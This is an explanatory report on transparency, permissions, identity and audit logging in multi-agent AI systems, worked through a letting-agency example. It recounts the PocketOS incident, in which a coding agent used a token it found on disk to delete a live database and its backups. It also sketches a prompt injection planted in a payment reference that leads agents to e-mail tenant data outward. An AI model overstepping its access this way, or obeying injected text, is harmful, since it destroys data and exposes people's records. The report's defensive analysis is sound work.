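The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer and colleagues presented at a conference in June 2026, is still the best available survey of disclosure by deployed agents. It covers 30 agents and draws on public information and correspondence with the developers. It found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, or 56%. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the 30 agents had formal safety and evaluation documents of their own. *AI Agent Safety Transparency Gap* (Liarokapis, 2026) reports that 25 had no disclosed internal safety results and 23 had no evidence of outside testing.

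A company may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing, so these figures measure disclosure rather than safety. The AI Agent Index reports that its researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% had responded by publication, with substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents. More responses might have closed some of the gaps.

The counts also concern what companies publish about a product in general, whereas the clerk needs to know about one particular run. A company could publish an excellent safety report and still hide every brief, or the reverse. The AI Agent Index records in its entry for Codex that users could see a summary of what the agent did and switch to a fuller transcript. OpenAI has since encrypted the briefs, so the entry is now incomplete for Sol and Terra.

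### Reasons for hiding the details

Sakana AI's case rests on trade secrets. It has published the research behind Fugu, so its remaining secrets are mainly later improvements, the current pool and how the trained model matches workers to tasks. A rival could learn much of that matching from examples, in the way that Ruan and colleagues' small orchestrator improved by imitating a stronger one.

OpenAI has not explained its change, but many developers suspect a similar motive. Companies sometimes train a model on the output of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The Decoder notes that people had recently suspected the Chinese company Zhipu AI of distilling GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Briefs would be useful training material because they show how a strong model breaks up a problem.

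The Decoder considers a more innocent explanation just as plausible. The encrypted briefs may simply extend an existing OpenAI practice. The company encrypts some intermediate material so that a customer's software can hold it and return it with a later request, which means OpenAI doesn't need to keep readable text on its own servers.

Encryption can also serve security. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* recommends that agents encrypt their messages and check a digital signature before acting on an instruction, so that an attacker cannot forge one. This is a good reason to stop outsiders from reading or altering a brief, but not to hide it from the customer.

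Products may also show users less to avoid clutter. A large swarm may make thousands of tool calls, and hardly any user would want to read them all. Even a small team produces more text than most people need. OpenAI's Codex documentation from April describes a main agent that waits for all the requested results and returns one combined response, which seems a sensible default. But avoiding clutter doesn't justify leaving the details out of the record, because a product can hide them behind a button and still let people read them when something goes wrong.

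The argument that disclosure would help rivals copy the system is stronger than the others, but it justifies only part of what the companies hide. A customer who learns that three named models worked on one request learns very little about how Fugu chooses among them. A rival would need thousands of such lists, matched with their requests, to copy that process. Sakana AI might reply that it cannot tell ordinary customers from rivals, who could pay for enough requests to collect the lists. It could limit that risk by disclosing the names only when a customer asks or only to verified businesses.

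### Reasons for showing them

Debugging is the most immediate reason for developers to be able to read the brief a main agent gives its sub-agent. Suppose a sub-agent deletes a file it should have kept. Either the main agent gave it the wrong task, or the sub-agent misunderstood the right one. The developer may need to change the main agent's instructions in the first case and the sub-agent's in the second. If the brief is encrypted, the developer can see the deletion but can't tell which happened, or read the brief before the sub-agent acts on it.

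OpenAI already hid other material from Codex users, including the model's reasoning and the compressed summaries that replace the early parts of a long conversation. *Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that a brief is different because it directs another agent to act, while reasoning stays inside one model. This distinction is persuasive for reasoning but less so for the summaries. If a summary leaves out the clerk's exception, the agent will carry on without it, just as it would if a brief omitted it. The same argument would support giving customers access to the summaries.

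Businesses may also need the briefs for compliance. Vaughan writes that company rules on agents increasingly require records showing who authorised an action, what context the agent had, what it decided, and whether that was consistent with policy. Encrypting the briefs removes much of the evidence about context and decisions. OpenAI similarly says, in an article on how it uses Codex internally, that security teams need records that explain an agent's behaviour. It does not say there that these records must include briefs, but it is difficult to explain what a sub-agent did without knowing its instructions.

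Informed consent requires earlier disclosure. The letting agency cannot meaningfully agree to share tenants' names and debts with other companies unless it knows before the run which companies might receive them. Fugu's basic version comes close to providing this, because customers can review the models and exclude some. Users of Ultra and Max can only accept the whole pool or choose another product. A list of possible recipients may be enough for consent, but it would not help anyone investigate a mistake.

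The case for showing briefs is sensible, but it relies more on reasoning and individual complaints than on measurement. Vaughan does not count the failures that developers could not diagnose because of the change. Some failures would have been easy to explain from the commands and output alone. Losing access to the brief matters most when a sub-agent did something reasonable that the user had ruled out, as in the letting agency's case, because nothing in its actions looks like an error.

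### An encrypted message with a readable copy

Under Remizov's proposal, the main agent would send each brief in two versions, one encrypted and one readable. Codex would pass the encrypted version to the sub-agent, as it does now, and save the readable version in the developer's history. It would reject a brief whose readable version was empty and limit each communication to 8 KiB in total, roughly 8,000 characters. Remizov also wrote code for a setting with three choices: encryption alone, encryption with a readable copy, and plain text.

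TrueWatch, which sells monitoring software, already does something similar. It encrypts messages between its service and agents on customers' machines, but keeps the display, history and audit records readable. It says this is to protect the connection. If OpenAI also wants to protect messages in transit, or to avoid storing readable text on its own servers, it would give up little by providing customers with a readable local copy.

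If the aim is to prevent copying, the compromise largely fails, because a rival can become a customer and save the readable copies. But encryption alone doesn't fully prevent copying either. Vaughan suggests telling the main agent to write a one-line summary of each task to a file before it starts a sub-agent, and a rival could do the same. Encryption still makes copying harder, because the summaries would be less useful than full briefs and the model might not always write them. OpenAI has not publicly argued that this extra difficulty is worth taking the briefs away from every honest customer.

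The proposal also has a technical weakness. The main agent would write both versions, and Codex could not compare them because it cannot decrypt one. The readable copy might include the exception for disputed bills while the encrypted brief left it out. This could happen without deception, since a model that writes the same instruction twice may word it differently.

OpenAI could fix this, because its servers handle the unencrypted text. They could produce the readable copy directly from the brief that the sub-agent receives, or certify that the two match. Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts* describes one possible component, a signed receipt containing a hash, which is a short code calculated from a message's text so that altering the text changes the code. The receipt would solve the problem only if OpenAI calculated the hash from the brief the sub-agent read, because a hash of the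 readable copy would prove only that nobody had changed the copy.

With that correction, the compromise looks better for business customers than encryption alone. A readable copy leaves any personal details from the brief on the developer's machine, but Codex already stored briefs there before June.

### What the clerk would need to see

The clerk doesn't need anything like a full technical log. A short list, available from the finished task, would be enough to show what ran:

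| Agent | Model and company | Instructions it received | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Model A, company X | Chase overdue rent, but leave out tenants who dispute the bill. | Created three sub-agents |
| Ledger reader | Model B, company Y | List the accounts in arrears, with names, addresses and amounts owed. | Reported 14 accounts |
| Letter writer | Model B, company Y | Draft a demand for each account in arrears. | Saved 14 drafts |
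| Sender | Model A, company X | Send each saved draft to the tenant named in it. | Sent 14 e-mails |

The clerk could see within a minute that the exception appears only in the first row. The clerk needs the instructions of every agent whose work led to the letters. The sender was the only agent to contact anyone outside the agency, but showing its brief alone would not have worked because there is nothing wrong with that brief. The agency can use the models' names to identify which companies handled its tenants' details, though the names do not help to find this mistake.

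The provider could still withhold a great deal, including the models' reasoning, the orchestrator's standing instructions and its reasons for choosing each model. It should have ordinary software compile the list from the messages the agents received. If the orchestrator wrote the list afterwards, it might put back the exception it had dropped.

A provider that built the assistant on Fugu could not report which models the three sub-agents used or what instructions they received. A provider that used Codex with Sol or Terra, as they worked in July 2026, could report what each sub-agent did but not its instructions, so the clerk could not see where the exception disappeared.

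## How permissions and identity pass to a sub-agent

A record of the rent task can show that the sender sent 14 e-mails, but not what else it could have done, such as writing to landlords or changing the ledger. That depends on the permissions the orchestrator gave the sender when creating it, and on whether the agency's other systems could tell the sender apart from the clerk.

### Inherited access

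The simplest design gives a sub-agent whatever permissions its parent has. OpenAI's Codex works roughly this way. According to its documentation from May 2026, a sub-agent inherits the session's sandbox policy, which limits what the program may access on the computer. A developer can write a file that restricts a particular sub-agent to reading, but Codex reapplies any choices the developer has made during the session, even if the file sets different defaults. A developer who loosens the limits to finish one difficult job may therefore loosen them for the sub-agents as well.

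Inheritance needs no setup, and a sub-agent doesn't stop halfway because somebody forgot to grant a permission. It also suits sub-agents created at run time, because nobody can prepare a list of permissions for each one without knowing in advance which will exist. If the parent can only read files, inheritance is fairly safe too.

Plain inheritance works badly at the letting agency. The orchestrator needs access to both the ledger and the outgoing mail because one sub-agent reads the ledger and another sends e-mail. If both inherit all of its permissions, the ledger reader can also send e-mail, and the sender can also read every tenant's payment history. Neither sub-agent needs the extra access, and it gives each one another way to do harm if it makes a mistake.

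### The PocketOS deletion

An incident in April 2026 showed how much damage an AI coding agent can do with one powerful credential. PocketOS, which serves car-rental businesses, kept its database with the hosting company Railway. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, a Cursor agent reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and the backups stored with it while working on a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing.

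Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the agent had found a long-lived access token (a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password) on disk. It sent the token to an old part of Railway's programming interface, which treated the request like one from any automated script. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes the token as valid for a whole account. Deletions through the interface took effect at once, while a person using the dashboard had 48 hours to undo one. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to the interface.

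The published accounts mention no sub-agent, and they don't suggest that anyone tricked the agent. Still, the case shows a weakness in any scheme that limits only the credentials an agent receives. This token worked for whoever held it, so once the agent could read the file, its own permissions no longer limited it. If ten sub-agents had inherited access to the same disk, each would have had a chance to find the token.

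*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, describes two protections. One is a token vault, which keeps the real credential and gives the agent only a reference to it. The vault then makes the call itself or issues a token for that single use. The other is a token that works only with a fresh signature from a private key, so a copied token is useless without the key. Both protections help only if the company also removes its old tokens from places where agents can read them.

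Only indirect figures are available on how common over-broad access is. Otsuka and colleagues cite data collected by others, in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. The rest run them on shared keys (45.6%) or on credentials inherited from people. Agents on a shared key must all have the same access, so these figures suggest that many organisations cannot narrow permissions for each sub-agent even if they want to. The figures don't measure how much of the agents' access was unnecessary or how often it caused harm.

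### The confused deputy

An agent can also misuse access it does need if it becomes a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The attacker steals no password, and every identity check succeeds because the requests really do come from the deputy.

Suppose a tenant pays part of the rent and types a message into the payment reference asking the assistant to e-mail the full list of arrears to an outside address. The ledger reader copies the message into its report. The orchestrator mistakes it for an instruction and includes it in the sender's brief, and the sender e-mails the list. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions for an agent in text the agent reads. The tenant had no access to the list or the agency's mail, but the assistant had access to both.

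Giving each sub-agent less access helps only partly here. A ledger reader without mail access cannot send the list, but it can pass the request to an agent that can. The agency would also need to limit the sending agent to addresses already on file, or keep agents from treating text in the ledger as instructions.

Standard login checks do not catch this problem because they confirm only that the agent holds a valid token with the right permissions. Otsuka and colleagues find the same risk in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An agent that has logged in to an MCP server can use every tool on it without a separate check for each. The tools also share the server's privileges, so an attacker may be able to make a harmless-looking tool perform a sensitive action.

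### Authority that can only shrink

Security researchers have a general rule for delegation: each step may narrow the set of permitted actions but never widen it. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed architecture for enforcing rules on agents while they run, states it as an intersection of sets. If A₀ is the authority of the person who started the task and A₁ to Aₖ are the permissions of the agents down to depth k, the agent at depth k may do only what appears in every set:

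A = A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ

Each additional agent brings another set of permitted actions to the intersection, so it can remove actions but not add any. If no actions remain, the software must not start the sub-agent.

At the letting agency, the clerk is permitted to do six relevant things, and the agency allows the orchestrator to do four of them. Suppose the ledger reader and the sender use existing accounts in the accounting and mail software, and both accounts permit more than the job requires.

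| Person or agent | Own permissions | What it may do in this task |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Read ledger, change ledger, read drafts, save drafts, e-mail tenants, e-mail landlords | All six |
| Orchestrator | Read ledger, read drafts, save drafts, e-mail tenants | All four |
| Ledger reader | Read ledger, change ledger | Read ledger |
| Sender | Read drafts, e-mail tenants, e-mail landlords | Read drafts, e-mail tenants |

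The ledger reader's account would let it change the ledger, but the orchestrator lacks that permission, so the ledger reader cannot change it either. For the same reason, the sender cannot write to landlords.

Revocation, the withdrawal of a permission, works the same way. If, in the middle of the task, the agency suspends the clerk's right to e-mail tenants, the orchestrator and the sender lose it as well. If the agency revokes the orchestrator's access, the ledger reader and the sender also lose theirs. Revoking only the ledger reader's access does not affect the sender, because neither is above the other in the chain.

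All of this depends on what the tools check. If the mail software checks only the sender's own account, it will let the sender write to landlords even if the chain does not permit it. Besanson treats this as a distinct kind of failure and requires tools to apply the authority of the whole chain. An agency using ordinary mail software may need to put another program in front of it to meet that requirement.

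Strict intersection is also open to a reasonable objection, because people often ask colleagues to do things they are not allowed to do themselves. A clerk who cannot see why a tenant disputes a bill might still need a yes-or-no answer from somebody who can. Under strict intersection, a sub-agent working for the clerk could not look up that answer. The agency could provide a separate service that reads the dispute file and returns only "yes" or "no", but that service would have authority its callers lack, which makes a confused deputy possible. The service would be safest as a small piece of ordinary software that can answer only that question.

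Narrower permissions alone would not have protected the tenant with the disputed bill, because the sender was allowed to e-mail tenants. Besanson's design treats conditions such as a tenant's dispute status as constraints that are passed along with the authority. If a sub-agent lacks the information to check a binding constraint, the orchestrator must check it before handing over the work. The sender sees only finished drafts, so the orchestrator would have to check each tenant's dispute status first.

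This would work if somebody had turned the clerk's sentence into a formal constraint before the orchestrator could drop it. Besanson's test, a simulated purchasing task run with 50 random seeds, did not cover that step. SARC allowed no violations of its binding rules in the test as long as the rules were exact. The design comes close to guaranteeing that result, and Besanson does not offer it as an estimate of performance in real use.

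### Exchanging one token for another

Companies need a way to carry these limits from one system to another. Much of the web does this with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person, for example, give a calendar application permission to read their airline bookings without giving it their password. An authorisation server issues the application a token, and the airline's system accepts it only for requests within its stated scope.

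Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, extend this to a program that calls another program on a user's behalf. At the letting agency it could work as follows:

1. The clerk logs in, and the orchestrator obtains a token to act for the clerk.
2. When the orchestrator starts the sender, the assistant's software gives the authorisation server that token and a second one identifying the sender. It asks for a new token that works only with the mail service and only for writing to tenants.
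3. The server checks both tokens and its own policy. The clerk's token may include a field called "may_act", which names who is allowed to act for the clerk.
4. If the checks succeed, the server issues the new token, and the sender presents it to the mail service.

The main contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "clerk",
  "scope": "email-tenants",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sender",
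    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" (for "subject") identifies the person on whose behalf the work is done. The outer "act" identifies the current actor, and the nested "act" identifies the previous one. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest actor innermost.

Jones and colleagues distinguish this form of delegation from impersonation. If the software supplies only the clerk's token, the new token can identify only the clerk, and the mail service cannot tell the sender from the clerk. The demand to the tenant would then look like the clerk's own work.

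The mail service must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor. The specification makes the earlier actors in the nested record "informational only", so the mail service may not refuse a request because the orchestrator is listed there. The authorisation server therefore has to work out the narrower scope when it issues the token, and the specification leaves that to each organisation's policy.

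Revocation also doesn't automatically pass down the chain. The exchange happens once, and afterwards the old and new tokens aren't closely linked. If the agency cancels the orchestrator's token, the sender's remains valid until it expires, unless the agency has built a way to cancel that too. Short lifetimes reduce the problem. The new token lasts a minute in one of the specification's examples but an hour in another, which would be plenty of time to send 14 letters.

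Several engineers are trying to close these gaps through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for preserving, extending and checking the chain of actors. It offers six versions, which differ in how much of the chain each system can see. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the more basic problem that existing standards have no consistent way to describe who is acting for whom. Both are drafts by individuals, and the IETF has not adopted either as a standard.

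### Tokens that the holder can restrict

Token exchange requires a request to the authorisation server for every new sub-agent. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a type of token for cloud services, called a macaroon, that avoids this. Whoever holds a macaroon can add restrictions to it without asking anyone, but cannot remove existing ones.

The method relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can calculate the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. The mail service starts with a secret K that only it knows and issues a macaroon with an identifier and the code s₀. Each new restriction, which Birgisson and colleagues call a caveat, uses the previous code as the key for the next:

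s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "recipients: tenants only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "expires: 15:05")

A macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats and only the latest code. The orchestrator, which holds s₀, adds both caveats and gives the sender the version ending in s₂. The sender could add a third caveat, for instance to limit a further sub-agent to writing to one tenant. It cannot remove the time limit, because that would require s₁, which it never received. When the sender tries to send a letter, the mail service repeats the calculation from K and checks that the final code matches and that the request meets every caveat.

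Macaroons suit sub-agents created at run time because the orchestrator can make a narrower token for each one as it starts it. They take so little computation to make that each can last only seconds, so many will expire before anyone needs to revoke them. However, the orchestrator must keep its own broad macaroon out of the sub-agent's reach, or the sub-agent can use that one instead.

Macaroons could also have stopped the wrong demand. A caveat can require fresh proof from another system before the service accepts a request. The agency's software could add one to every macaroon for rent demands, requiring the ledger system to confirm that the tenant does not dispute the bill. The check would happen just before the letter was sent, whatever the brief contained. But if the agency let the orchestrator choose the caveats, an orchestrator that left the exception out of the brief would probably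 leave it out of the caveats too.

Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires the secret K. The agency could not use macaroons with its mail service unless that service supported them. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that avoids this limit.

### Authenticated delegation

Token exchange and macaroons can carry authority, but neither provides much information about what an AI agent is. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding it through three linked tokens:

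- A user ID token identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- An agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- A delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to check for revocation.

An outside service can check with the provider that handled the user's login to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whose agent it is, and what that person authorised.

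South and colleagues also argue that permissions shouldn't exist only in a prompt, because a model may misinterpret words such as "sensitive data" and an attacker may get it to ignore a restriction. Ordinary software can keep a folder read-only whatever the model does. They therefore recommend starting with fixed limits on resources, such as files, databases and websites, and using plain language to supplement them. To make this manageable, an AI model could translate a user's request into formal rules for the user to review.

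The review step is the most useful part for the letting agency. If the assistant translated the request as "may e-mail: tenants in arrears", the clerk could notice the missing exception before any e-mail was sent. The clerk would only need to make one short check at the start of the task, although people who see too many such requests tend to approve them without reading.

The proposal fits the orchestrator better than its sub-agents, because the user signs the delegation token. The clerk doesn't know that a sender will exist and would not want to sign a token for each of 300 agents in a swarm. It might work for the clerk to sign one token for the orchestrator, which would then use token exchange or macaroons to pass narrower authority to the agents below it. South and colleagues don't test this combination, and they leave open how reliably a model can translate requests into rules.

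### Identity for agents that live for seconds

All these methods need a way to tell agents apart. This is harder than identifying a person, who has one body and usually keeps the same name for life, because an agent may exist for ten seconds, run as a thousand identical copies, and behave differently on the same input.

The most developed approach identifies the running program rather than the AI model. Under SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software inside a company's systems, a program requests a short-lived certificate when it starts. The issuing software first checks details such as the user account the program runs under and the packaged copy of the code it came from, so another program cannot get the certificate merely by requesting it. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE in production together with OAuth and related IETF work.

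This scheme suits short-lived agents because it issues certificates automatically, but it may be too coarse for sub-agents. If the assistant runs the ledger reader and the sender inside one program, they will share a certificate unless the provider separates them. The certificate also doesn't show what a sub-agent was told to do. Otsuka and colleagues write that current methods authenticate "the *container* of identity", and a correctly identified agent can exceed its task a moment later.

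In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to tie an agent's identity to what it runs. Their identifier combines hashes of the agent's program and security settings with its user's identity and a readable name, so nobody can swap the program unnoticed. To show that it ran the registered program correctly, the agent produces a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that reveals no private details. Other proofs cover the agent's settings and a face check of the user.

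On a computer with an Apple M1 chip, each stage took 15 to 40 seconds to prove but only 14 to 93 milliseconds to verify. The full sequence of face check, settings check and three turns of work took about 163 seconds. That might be acceptable for one agent making an expensive purchase, but a sub-agent writing a letter could finish long before it had proved its identity. Each agent also needs an entry on a blockchain, a shared public record, which is a lot of setup for a sub-agent that exists for a few seconds.

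The large language model usually runs on another company's servers, so the system proves that an answer came from those servers and that the agent's program processed it correctly. It cannot prove that the answer was sensible, so a sender with a flawless Binding Agent ID could still send a demand to the wrong tenant.

Few of these ideas are in everyday use for chains of agents:

| Method | State of development | Main gap for sub-agents |
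|---|---|---|
| Inherited permissions | In use, for example in Codex | Gives sub-agents access they don't need |
| SPIFFE | In production, for example at Block | Identifies the program, not its task |
| OAuth token exchange | Published IETF specification | Earlier actors have no effect on access decisions |
| Verifiable actor chains | Individual IETF draft, June 2026 | No agreed standard yet |
| Macaroons | Published design with a prototype | The receiving service must support them |
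| Authenticated delegation | Proposal | The user must sign for each agent |
| SARC | Prototype checker and a simulation | Tools must respect the whole chain's authority |
| Binding Agent ID | Prototype | Proofs take longer than many sub-agents live |

Another IETF draft, AIMS, would combine SPIFFE certificates with OAuth and link each agent to a responsible person or organisation. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026, its security considerations section still read "TODO Security". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. It covers topics including identification, permissions and prompt injection, but gives no implementation instructions. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no production-ready standard lets every service in a long chain trace authority back to the person who gave it.

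The letting agency can create three accounts in advance: one that only reads the ledger, one that only saves drafts and one that only e-mails tenants at addresses on file. The orchestrator can still create any sub-agents it needs during a task, but ordinary software gives each of them at most one of those accounts. This is cruder than issuing a new token for every sub-agent, and the mail service couldn't distinguish between two sub-agents using the same account. But it would prevent the sub-agent that reads the ledger from sending e-mail, and the agency could set it up with the account settings that most business software already has.

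## Keeping a record that can be audited

Separate accounts would limit what each sub-agent at the letting agency could do, but they would also leave three records. The accounting software would show that someone read the ledger, the drafts folder would hold 14 letters, and the mail service would list 14 sent messages. Anyone trying to explain the wrong demand would have to connect these records to each other and to the clerk's request.

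### How a trace is built

A trace usually connects log entries from different agents. It is a time-ordered record of a run that includes model calls, tool calls and hand-overs between agents. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring software, builds traces from spans. Each span describes one piece of work, such as a model call or a sub-agent's run, and gives its start and end times. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* explains that a span also carries the trace's ID, its own ID and the ID of its parent, the span it forms part of. The first span, called the root, has no parent.

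The spans can come from different computers and arrive in any order. Software rebuilds the tree by matching each parent ID to another span's own ID. A shortened trace of the rent task might look like this, with simple numbers in place of real IDs and OpenTelemetry's names for the operations:

| Span | Parent | Operation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | invoke_agent | The orchestrator ran |
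| 2 | 1 | chat | The orchestrator's model planned the work |
| 3 | 1 | invoke_agent | The ledger reader ran |
| 4 | 3 | execute_tool | The ledger reader queried the ledger |
| 5 | 1 | invoke_agent | The letter writer ran |
| 6 | 5 | execute_tool | The letter writer saved a draft (one of 14) |
| 7 | 1 | invoke_agent | The sender ran |
| 8 | 7 | execute_tool | The sender sent an e-mail (one of 14) |

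An investigator who starts from the e-mail in span 8 can follow the parent IDs to the sender in span 7 and the orchestrator in span 1. The clerk is a person and has no span, so the provider has to add the clerk's identity to span 1.

This path leaves out the agent that wrote the letter, because a parent ID shows which agent started another but not whose work the second agent used. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues note that a trace records what each step did, but an investigator has to infer what the step relied on. OpenTelemetry supports optional links between spans that are not parent and child. Its own example is a job that a system queues and runs later. A provider could also use a link to connect the sender's span to the letter writer's.

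The tree also depends on every program passing the IDs to the next one in a format that other software can read. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a proposal from the developers of Drupal, a system for running websites, describes the problems that arise without such a format. Drupal's software used tags to connect an agent's calls with those of its sub-agents, but nobody had documented the format. Every dashboard needed its own code to decode the tags, and when the developers introduced a new tag, no existing tool could read it.

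### What the standard trace leaves out

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out what software should record about an agent. It requires very little:

| Information | Status |
|---|---|
| Type of operation, AI provider | Required |
| Agent's name and ID, model requested | Required only if available or applicable |
| Model that produced the response | Recommended |
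| Instructions, messages, list of tools | Off unless someone turns it on |

Even the required provider name may be wrong. Many companies' services accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the software may record "openai" for a model that another company runs.

AOrchestra defines a sub-agent by its instruction, context, tools and model. By default, a standard trace includes only the model, and only if its name is available to the software. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also leaves out the arguments and results of tool calls unless someone turns them on. In the rent task, span 8 would show that the sender used the mail tool at a certain time, but not whom it wrote to or what the letter said. The trace would place every agent correctly in the tree, but nobody could tell from it that the exception was missing.

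These defaults are sensible because prompts and letters take up a lot of storage, often contain sensitive information, and may need stricter access rules than ordinary performance data. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the span. It had not yet settled on a common format for those references.

Turning everything on would still leave one gap. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that the agent fields identify the software that ran, which is what a developer needs, but not who authorised it or under what limits. A provider would have to add that information itself, perhaps from the tokens that carry the agents' permissions.

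The conventions are also unfinished. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, with all of them still marked "Development". TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* reports that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. Products already use the conventions to different degrees. In May, OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* listed full traces for VS Code Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. It listed only log events and performance figures for Codex, and Claude Code's traces were in beta.

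### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues work out what a record needs by starting from the verdict an auditor should be able to give:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action in question, c is the context in which it happened, and ν is whether it complied with a stated rule. The responsible component or chain of components is r, and σ is the protection that makes the evidence trustworthy. Each part of the verdict depends on one condition:

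| Condition | Main measures | Question at the letting agency |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the necessary details that survive | Does the log contain all 14 e-mails, with their recipients and text? |
| Coverage of the whole run | Share of phases in the log; amount of work in the missing phases | Did the sender retry any e-mail, and did anyone approve it? |
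| Checkable policies | Share of rules that the log can decide | Did any demand go to a tenant who disputes the bill? |
| Attributable responsibility | Share of actions with a full chain | Does each e-mail lead back to the clerk? |
| Protected evidence | Level of protection, from none to signed | Could someone have changed the log after the complaint? |

The first two conditions need two measures each because a single percentage can mislead. A log that lists every tool call but omits the arguments would score 100% for coverage and close to zero for detail. OpenTelemetry's default settings produce a log close to this. A log that covers 90% of the phases could be missing a single step or a thousand.

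Missing phases can change how an auditor interprets an action. Suppose a policy check blocks an e-mail, the agent rewords it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the final e-mail, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or found a way around them. Nian and colleagues also note that a gap in the log may mean either that a phase never happened or that the software failed to record it. Markers at the start and end of each phase might distinguish the two cases.

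Under one paper's definition, a run is auditable if every main measure reaches a threshold that suits the deployment. The paper doesn't suggest any thresholds, so two companies could both describe their systems as auditable while keeping very different logs.

They also argue that the monitoring dashboards companies already have may not be enough for an audit. A dashboard may show prompts and tool names but omit approvals and the caller's identity, and its records may not be protected against changes. An operator could then see that something happened without having enough evidence to judge it.

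### Attribution completeness in the rent task

The main measure of responsibility is attribution completeness:

AC = relevant actions with a fully recovered chain ÷ all relevant actions

A chain links the agent that acted to the person who started the task. Relevant actions include tool calls, database queries, approvals and hand-overs between agents.

Suppose the provider's trace covers everything except the e-mails. The mail service keeps a separate log, which records the sender but not the orchestrator or the clerk, because the mail tool did not pass on the trace ID.

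| Action | Number | Full chain | Chain in the logs | Fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-over to a sub-agent | 3 | Orchestrator, clerk | Orchestrator, clerk | 3 |
| Ledger query | 1 | Ledger reader, orchestrator, clerk | Ledger reader, orchestrator, clerk | 1 |
| Saved draft | 14 | Letter writer, orchestrator, clerk | Letter writer, orchestrator, clerk | 14 |
| E-mail | 14 | Sender, orchestrator, clerk | Sender | 0 |

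AC = (3 + 1 + 14 + 0) ÷ 32 = 18 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.56

The logs contain every action, but only 56% of actions have a full chain. The recovered chains have an average length of 2.0, compared with 2.9 if nothing were missing. Both measures count only the unbroken part of the chain nearest the action. If the mail log named the sender and the clerk but left out the orchestrator, the recovered chain would still have a length of one.

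Passing the trace ID to the mail service would raise attribution completeness to 100%. But the score can be high even when the most important record is incomplete. If the logs had lost the chain for only the e-mail to the tenant with the disputed bill, the score would be 31 ÷ 32, or 97%, and the tenant would be no better off. A stricter threshold would make sense for actions that affect people outside the agency. Even a complete chain shows only who passed work to whom, so finding the agent that lost the exception is a separate task.

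### How one missing field can defeat a rule

An auditor who checks a rule against a log can find that the system complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log is insufficient to tell. Nian and colleagues analyze only structural rules, which software can check mechanically, such as requiring user approval before a particular tool runs.

They prove in a few lines that a rule is undecidable if a field it requires is missing from the record of every step that could help decide it, however many events the log contains. Deciding the rule requires all its fields, and the combined record lacks one.

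Suppose the letting agency has a rule against sending a demand to any tenant who disputes the bill. To check compliance, an auditor needs to know who received each e-mail and whether that tenant was disputing the bill at the time. If the log format has no field for dispute status, nobody can check the rule for any of the 14 e-mails. Nor can anyone check other rules that depend on that field, such as a ban on late fees for disputed bills. Recording the agents' conversations in more detail won't help unless the agents happen to mention the disputes.

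Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, and it is nearly true by definition. It also identifies only some of the logs that will fail. A log that records the dispute status of 13 tenants contains the field, so the proposition does not rule it out, but the log cannot settle the case of the fourteenth. But a rule that the log cannot decide may still be decidable with other evidence. The agency could look up the dispute in its ledger if the ledger keeps a dated history. If the ledger shows only the current status, the evidence may disappear once the agency and the tenant settle the dispute.

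The proposition is most useful as advice about timing. A provider that writes down the rules first can work out which fields the rules require and add them with little effort. After the run, it may be impossible to recover an unrecorded field.

### Protecting the log from changes

The tenant has little reason to trust a log that the agency or the provider could have edited after the complaint. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

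- Level 0 has none, so someone with access can change an entry unnoticed.
- Level 1 is append-only. Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptographic code ties them together.
- Level 2 links the entries in a chain of hashes, the short codes that change whenever the text changes.
- Level 3 adds digital signatures, which an outsider can verify.

In a hash chain, the code for each entry depends on the previous code:

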